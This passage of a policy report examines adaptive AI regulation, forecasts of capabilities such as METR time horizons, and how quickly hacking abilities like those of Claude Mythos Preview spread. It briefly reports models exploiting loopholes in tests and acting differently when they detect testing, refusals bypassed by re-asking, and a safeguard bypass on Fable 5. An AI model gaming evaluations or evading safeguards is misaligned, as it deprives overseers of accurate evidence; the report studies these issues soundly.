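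Embedded evaluators can see evidence that would take an outside agency months to get, if it could get it at all. That should make reviews faster and better informed. But companies grant this access voluntarily, and the evaluators cannot change a rule or stop a release. If they find a serious problem, they can publish a warning, but the company or a government decides whether to act on it.

### What stands in the way

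Governments would need far more staff and money to respond well. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Private auditors could do some of the testing, but the government would still need people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

Courts may also limit how far an American agency can stretch an old statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Suppose a law covers models above a certain amount of "training compute", and a few years later the agency decides that the phrase should include long reasoning during use. Before 2024, a judge might have accepted that reading as reasonable. A judge today could reject it,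 and the law would not cover such reasoning until Congress changed it.

The ruling still lets Congress give an agency explicit discretion, so a statute could let the agency change both the threshold and what it measures. Legislators would have to foresee the need for that power, but not the technology itself. But Kornbluh points out that the Court has also allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. An agency with broad power to revise its rules could tighten them under one president and abandon them under the next.

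Companies have reason to dislike changing rules because they plan products and investments around them. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, which summarises a 2016 conference, treats this problem as one of the two main questions about adaptive rules, alongside how law can keep up with science. Publishing the review dates and the evidence in advance would at least help companies anticipate changes.

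Revisable rules do not help when a decision cannot be reversed. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy organisation, says adaptive management of natural resources is inappropriate when there is only one decision to make or the outcome is irreversible. The release of an open-weight model cannot be undone, so adaptive rules for such releases need to start cautiously.

### Does every control weaken as AI improves?

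Some writers on AI governance think revising the rules will eventually stop working, because every method of control weakens as models become more capable. They expect courts to find it harder to say who caused a harm when AI agents act with little supervision, and auditors to face more possible behaviours than they can test. They also expect compute limits to matter less as training becomes more efficient, and companies to drop voluntary promises when competition is fiercest.

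The evidence is strongest for compute limits. Barnett expects that if algorithms keep getting more efficient, compute-based controls will probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is one example of a company dropping a commitment because of competition. The claims about courts and auditors are plausible, but they rest mainly on reasoning about future systems, and better tools might help auditors catch up.

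Ansari's survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI during use, 15 of which already have a technical basis in commercial products. But these methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills, and none is adequate against a highly capable state. These weaknesses depend more on who is trying to evade the controls than on how capable the model is.

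Barnett also lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. He classes four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept international inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse. The remaining five, which include more efficient algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

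The claim is too broad, but learning by revision does have a real limit. Governments can repair a weak inspection agreement later, with some difficulty, but they have much less chance of finding AI chips that have scattered across thousands of hidden sites. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, so a register of chips would be easier to start today than after a catastrophe, and a government could close the register if it turned out to be unnecessary.

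## Whether AI capabilities can be forecast

A government relies on a forecast of AI capabilities when it schedules a review of its AI rules for next year, lowers a compute threshold by a fixed amount every year, or waits because it thinks dangerous models are several years away.

Forecasters are most successful at predicting the best models' average performance across many tests. It is harder to predict when a model will first have a particular skill, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems, and harder still to predict when a particular danger will arise. For instance, the date when a novice could make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help depends on several of the chatbot's skills, on its safeguards, and on how much of the laboratory work a novice can do.

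### The dispute over emergent abilities

The claim that skills appear suddenly as models grow owes much to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. The paper calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until about 10²³ operations, five times as many, so the timing of the jump in one family of models would not have predicted the timing in the other.

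In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed the apparently sudden emergence of abilities in larger models to how the tests were scored. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance rose gradually with model size instead of jumping. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

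For example, suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right, independent of the others.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Progress from one row to the next looks steady if a researcher counts correct digits, but if the researcher counts only fully correct answers on a 50-question test, the first two models would probably each score zero and the score would then rise sharply.

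Later work supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company forecast GPT-4's average error at predicting text from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 did very well on one test where larger models had until then done worse than smaller ones. Harsh scoring does not explain every jump, since Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their average error falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit.

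Snell and colleagues had some success at forecasting sudden jumps in capability in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They trained small models further on a task, which made the skill appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. In some cases they could then predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill. Developers have been increasing training compute roughly fourfold each year, so the method gives about a year's warning at best, and only for skills someone has thought to test for.

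A jump in measured capability that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter to a regulator, because many real tasks also require every step to succeed. Someone who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to make a pathogen has not made it. If a model's reliability at each step rises gradually from 80% to 90%, its chance of completing all ten more than triples. This calculation exaggerates the effect somewhat, since people can often repeat a step that failed. Testing the steps separately could give regulators more warning, because a test of the whole task may show no progress until the model is close to succeeding.

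### Combining many tests

Single tests are poor material for long forecasts, because models often go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, dealt with this by combining tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability *C*, and each test (or *benchmark*) a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. They assume that

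score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues then found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

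The capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no information about dates or compute, so it does not force the line to be straight.

Steady progress on this scale still looks sudden on any one benchmark. With a hypothetical slope of 5, a model one year of progress below the benchmark's difficulty would score 6%, a model level with it would score 50%, and a model one year above it would score 94%.

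Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a benchmark that involved images. Google's models tended to do the reverse. A forecaster who predicts the index correctly could therefore still misjudge either skill.

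### METR's time horizon

The index's units mean little to most people. METR uses a more intuitive measure, the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the model can handle, and the model usually finishes such a task much sooner than a person would.

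A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks in METR's tests, but that does not mean it can do half of all two-hour jobs. Nearly all the test tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Even on these tasks, a model's horizon is a poor guide to which ones it can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On those that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A regulator who knows a model's horizon still cannot tell which of those groups a dangerous task would fall into.

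METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. A January 2026 revision used 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time for the whole period remained about 7 months, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

The drop from 165 to 131 days came mainly from the new tasks, not from progress speeding up again. GPT-4 looked weaker on the new tasks than it had before, and GPT-5 looked stronger. METR thought the new set was better overall but accepted that it probably measured something slightly different.

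The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that is only about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

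Progress may also be uneven where METR's chart shows a straight line. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth between them probably took little improvement in ability. This can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises more steadily with human time on longer tasks.

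### From five hours to a working week

In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the longest horizon doubles every *d* months, it will be 5 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months. By December, 11 months later, it would be about 15 hours if the doubling time is 7 months and about 30 hours if it is 4.3 months.

A twofold difference is not large for these measurements, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from just under 3 hours to about 12. But the gap between the forecasts grows. After three years they are about 180 hours and 1,660 hours, a roughly ninefold difference. The lower figure is about a month of full-time work, and the higher one is most of a working year.

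The two forecasts look closer together when expressed as dates. Models reach 180 hours after 22 months on the faster trend and after 36 months on the slower one. Dates are probably more useful to a legislature, which can plan more easily for something that will happen in two or three years than for a capability that might be nine times larger than expected.

The actual outcome was hard to measure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the enlarged set by early 2026. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results from a set with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

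Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 42 hours in 11 months. Both forecasts were therefore too low, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

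Progress was much weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. The time horizon is therefore a better guide to skills such as programming and hacking than to those such as choosing a research direction.

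### Faster progress at Anthropic

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever caused it will continue at the same rate. This assumption looks doubtful at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026 with access to internal data. According to AP's summary (2026), they found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

There is considerable uncertainty about how fast AI capabilities are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation for this gap is that Anthropic's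 earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration could compound, and a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would underestimate progress by more each year. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

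Forecasters without access to data on unreleased models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration shows up once unreleased models are included. A regulator that relied on public results would lack the same evidence.

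Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company told investors that it "may imminently" do so. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2, so the measurement cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A law triggered by a rate of progress would have the same problem, and the developer would hold most of the data.

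### How far ahead of the trend was Claude Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks and had not caused a disaster.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like Epoch AI's general one and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is ahead of the line, so it counts as a *capability jump*, an improvement clearly larger than the earlier trend implied for that date.

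The sceptics had some grounds for doubt. Some were comparing GPT-5.5 with an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and the two were close. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which were too easy to separate them. The gap became obvious only when researchers released harder tests.

Most of those benchmarks measure *exploit development*, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence of a jump in this skill is strong, and Anthropic's tests on real software are consistent with it. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because no public benchmark was hard enough to measure that skill.

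Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 well-known organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and organisations find more flaws when they search harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget.

Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly used several other AI tools before Mythos Preview examined the code, found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Elsewhere the model seemed to raise fewer false alarms than its predecessors and to better judge which flaws were serious. That saves experts a lot of time, even if the model finds few new flaws.

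An error of seven months is fairly small for a forecast of a fast-moving technology. A planner who trusted the trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026, but it arrived in April. The difference hardly matters for a law that takes three years to pass, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that planned to finish replacing its old equipment in the autumn.

### The forecasters' record

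Researchers who follow the trends closely have also made inaccurate forecasts. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

In February METR estimated the time horizon of the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which was already half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, with ten months left. Seven weeks after making that forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimate was extremely imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra put more weight on the fact that the model could at least sometimes do 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours.

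Cotra revised her guess to over 100 hours by the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If the reported figure of about a working week is right, her first forecast was too low and the revised one may turn out too high.

Forecasting tournaments have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned experienced forecasters to predict benchmark results a year ahead. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), they expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50%. They overestimated progress in making image models resist deliberately misleading pictures, predicting 70% accuracy when the best model reached 67%.

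The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 that included AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then and the specialists 8.6%, so the specialists came closer, but both groups had thought it unlikely.

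A later survey by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), dealt more directly with a danger. It asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a team of expert virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most said after 2030. Tests then indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had probably reached that level already. The typical specialist had also put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained such abilities. Such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check those two estimates against a record.

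Forecasters have also often expected progress to come too soon. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. More recently, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5, the leading model that month, reached a little over two. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. For 2026, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was well above that, so Greenblatt's forecasts leaned too low in 2026 after leaning too high in 2025.

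*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress, also overestimated the initial pace. In a discussion begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%.

Forecasts based on benchmarks may overstate what models can do at work by far more than this. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability inside their companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because everyday research is messier than METR's tasks, and METR itself warns against treating its horizons as a measure of whole jobs. A gap this large is a good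 reason not to predict unemployment from the time horizon. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can make many attempts and keep the one that works.

### Gaps in the data

Better forecasting methods would not remove all of these errors, because the underlying data are limited. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the evidence. The audit covers 62 models up to August 2026. It is not exhaustive, but it includes many of the best-known systems.

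Only seven of the 62 models had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon. A regulator trying to work out what level of capability a compute threshold corresponds to would therefore have only seven examples, all of them closed models.

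Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample came from METR. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, most of the record has the same flaw, and agreement among those results is not independent confirmation. METR also revised its tests in January. Judging by seven models it measured both before and after the revision, a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Someone who combined the two sets of figures without adjusting them could easily mistake the change in tests for faster progress.

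Costa concludes that a forecast date means little without the tests and assumptions behind it, but not that forecasting is impossible. Governments could fill some of the gaps cheaply by requiring developers to report training compute confidentially, and by paying a second organisation to measure time horizons with its own tasks, including for open-weight models.

### Forecasts good enough to regulate on

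Forecasts of average performance are accurate enough to decide how often to review a rule and how many evaluators to hire, and to estimate when the current tests will become too easy. In the recent cases where researchers have compared forecasts with results, the forecasts were mostly off by months of progress, or a year or so. Preparing for the faster of two plausible trends would be sensible, because a government that hires evaluators a year too early wastes some salaries, but one that hires them a year late may have nobody able to test the models that matter.

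A rising average is a weak reason to restrict any particular model, however, because it does not show what that model can do. Forecasts of particular skills are more relevant but less reliable. A regulator can use them to decide which tests to start building, and may get several months' notice by testing models on the separate steps of a dangerous task. A statute that named the year a skill would arrive would probably be wrong, and the olympiad result suggests the error could be many years.

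No one has shown that they can forecast the date of a particular danger well enough for a rule to depend on it. This weakens both the argument for waiting because AI-assisted biological weapons are years away and the argument for a ban because they are about to arrive. Regulators do not need the date if a duty takes effect when a model reaches a specified test result, provided that someone tests each new model. In the virology case, the test already existed, and a government that had timed its safeguards by the experts' forecast would have introduced them at least five years late.

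## How much time passes between finding a capability and its spread

A government can cope with a capability that nobody predicted if someone finds it before release and it spreads slowly enough for people to prepare. Capabilities tend to spread in the same order. A developer tests a new model and may first offer it to selected customers. Rivals then build something comparable, a company publishes open weights at about the same level, and eventually many organisations use the capability in their work.

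Researchers have measured these intervals best for hacking, where the leading case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Interval | Best current figure |
|---|---|
| From first wide use inside the company to restricted release | 6 weeks |
| From restricted release to a public successor with hacking requests blocked | 9 weeks |
| From the leading model to comparable rivals | Weeks on some tests; Anthropic expected 6 to 12 months for many companies |
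| From the leading closed model to an open-weight model | 6 to 7 months for hacking, about 4 months for general ability |
| From availability to routine use in high-stakes work | Years, possibly decades |

### What a test before release can show

Bengio and colleagues describe an *evaluation gap*, meaning that a model's test results before release do not reliably show how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They reported in February 2026 that reliable testing had become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

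Testers can find a capability before or after it spreads, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found with Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. The other is a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

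These results may overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no staff watching it, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. The results may also understate the danger, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) while the model was still making progress. A run of that length cost only about $85 with Anthropic's earlier Opus models, so a serious attacker could afford much longer runs.

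In AISI's first published results, Mythos Preview also failed to finish the "Cooling Tower" range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. By late May, AISI had tested the version that Anthropic gave to partners in April, and it finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI. The earlier failure therefore did not reflect a limit of the model.

Users can add further abilities to a model after its release. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI hacking, argues that testing a model alone materially understates the risk, which also depends on the model's tools and freedom to act. Anthropic's partners, for instance, used a program that maps a body of code, starts several copies of the model to search different parts of it, and sorts what they find. Anthropic later offered this program to other security teams for use with its public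 models. The program made those models better at finding flaws, with no retraining.

Further training can add even more. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training. So two months of work made a model that was already public noticeably better at hacking. Other groups with enough computing power and skill could have tried the same thing. Before an open-weight release, testers should probably train a copy further to see what skills others could add, although they can only do this for skills they think to look for.

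### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic saw early in the training of Mythos Preview that the model was likely to be very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that, for the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's computers. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

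Anthropic found that one of its models could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, measured the model's abilities in March. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. It gave access to about 50 partners that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for defensive security work.

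This sequence is close to what advocates of control before release want. Anthropic noticed a capability well ahead of the earlier trend, let outsiders examine it, and limited who could use it. But it did all of this voluntarily. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, and it judged the risk of catastrophe to be low by that policy's measures. A less cautious company with the same model could have started selling it in April.

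### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

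Fixing the flaws was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Security experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094, or 62%, were real and serious. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14% of those reported and about 2% of the likely total.

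The 2% figure understates how quickly defenders worked. Most of the reports were recent, software makers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic probably missed some of the fixes. Even so, a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public Anthropic model and a new scanning tool. Much of the software that everyone shares had too few people to check and write fixes, and keeping the model restricted for longer would help only if those people could work through the list of flaws.

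On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect over 100 million people, so the company seems to have chosen them sensibly. But it also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need access to the best tools, and only about 200 had it.

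Publishing a software fix can help attackers. When Mozilla publishes a fix in Firefox's source code, anyone can read it and work out what was wrong, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and did so for six Firefox releases. Defenders therefore lose some of their head start unless they shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

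### From restricted to public release

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. It repeated this on 2 June, and a week later it released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

Anthropic's Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. This blunt approach avoided the need to distinguish honest security work from crime. Anthropic released the same model without some of these safeguards to a small group as Mythos 5. Many users complained that the blocks on Fable 5 were too broad.

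The blocks also had to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The June export controls on Anthropic's newest models came three days after this release, apparently because the US government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also conceded that perfect resistance to such methods was probably impossible. Because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled, it could withdraw them from all its customers at once. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

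The hacking abilities stayed restricted for much longer than nine weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that in November the latest version was still available only to vetted organisations. The restriction has a downside for society, because a small software firm that could have used the model to secure its product has to apply and wait, or use a weaker one.

### How quickly rivals catch up

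OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. On some hacking tests it nearly matched an early version of Mythos Preview, but not the version that partners received. Anthropic's lead was therefore a few weeks or several months, depending on the test. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach the level of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber and, like Anthropic, began with a limited release. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding flaws and developing fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, while an earlier OpenAI model managed 166 with the same tools. OpenAI rated the new model's hacking ability "Critical", one step above its predecessor's rating.

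A second large company has thus adopted staged release, which is encouraging for people who want defenders to have a head start. Staged release is still voluntary, though, and each additional developer at this level could choose differently. The government also pressed OpenAI at least once, asking it to limit an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

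### Open-weight copies

The time before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones is probably the most important interval for misuse, because released weights can't be recalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it in July 2026 by matching each new open model to the earlier closed model it most resembled. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months.

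The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and equal to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability.

The most recent estimate, from October, is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's figures suggest the gap had been shrinking, but the October estimate used a different method and shows no further narrowing.

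Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement in August was January or February, before Mythos Preview. So in mid-October, six months after Anthropic's announcement, the best open-weight model apparently had not caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would reproduce the jumps of April. A big advance may take longer to copy than an ordinary one, which would give defenders more time when they need it, but one case is not enough to rely on.

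Estimates of the gap in general ability depend on the tests used. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for models released between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found gaps of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, intentionally or not, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap.

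Once an open model catches up, using it is often much cheaper. AISI estimated that an attempt on its simulated network cost $85 with Opus models, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models with similar capabilities. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused to help, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Even if a government monitored every large data centre, it would not see someone using such a model on a home computer.

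Z.ai tried to give defenders some warning. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Maintainers also took two weeks, on average, to fix each serious flaw that Mythos Preview found.

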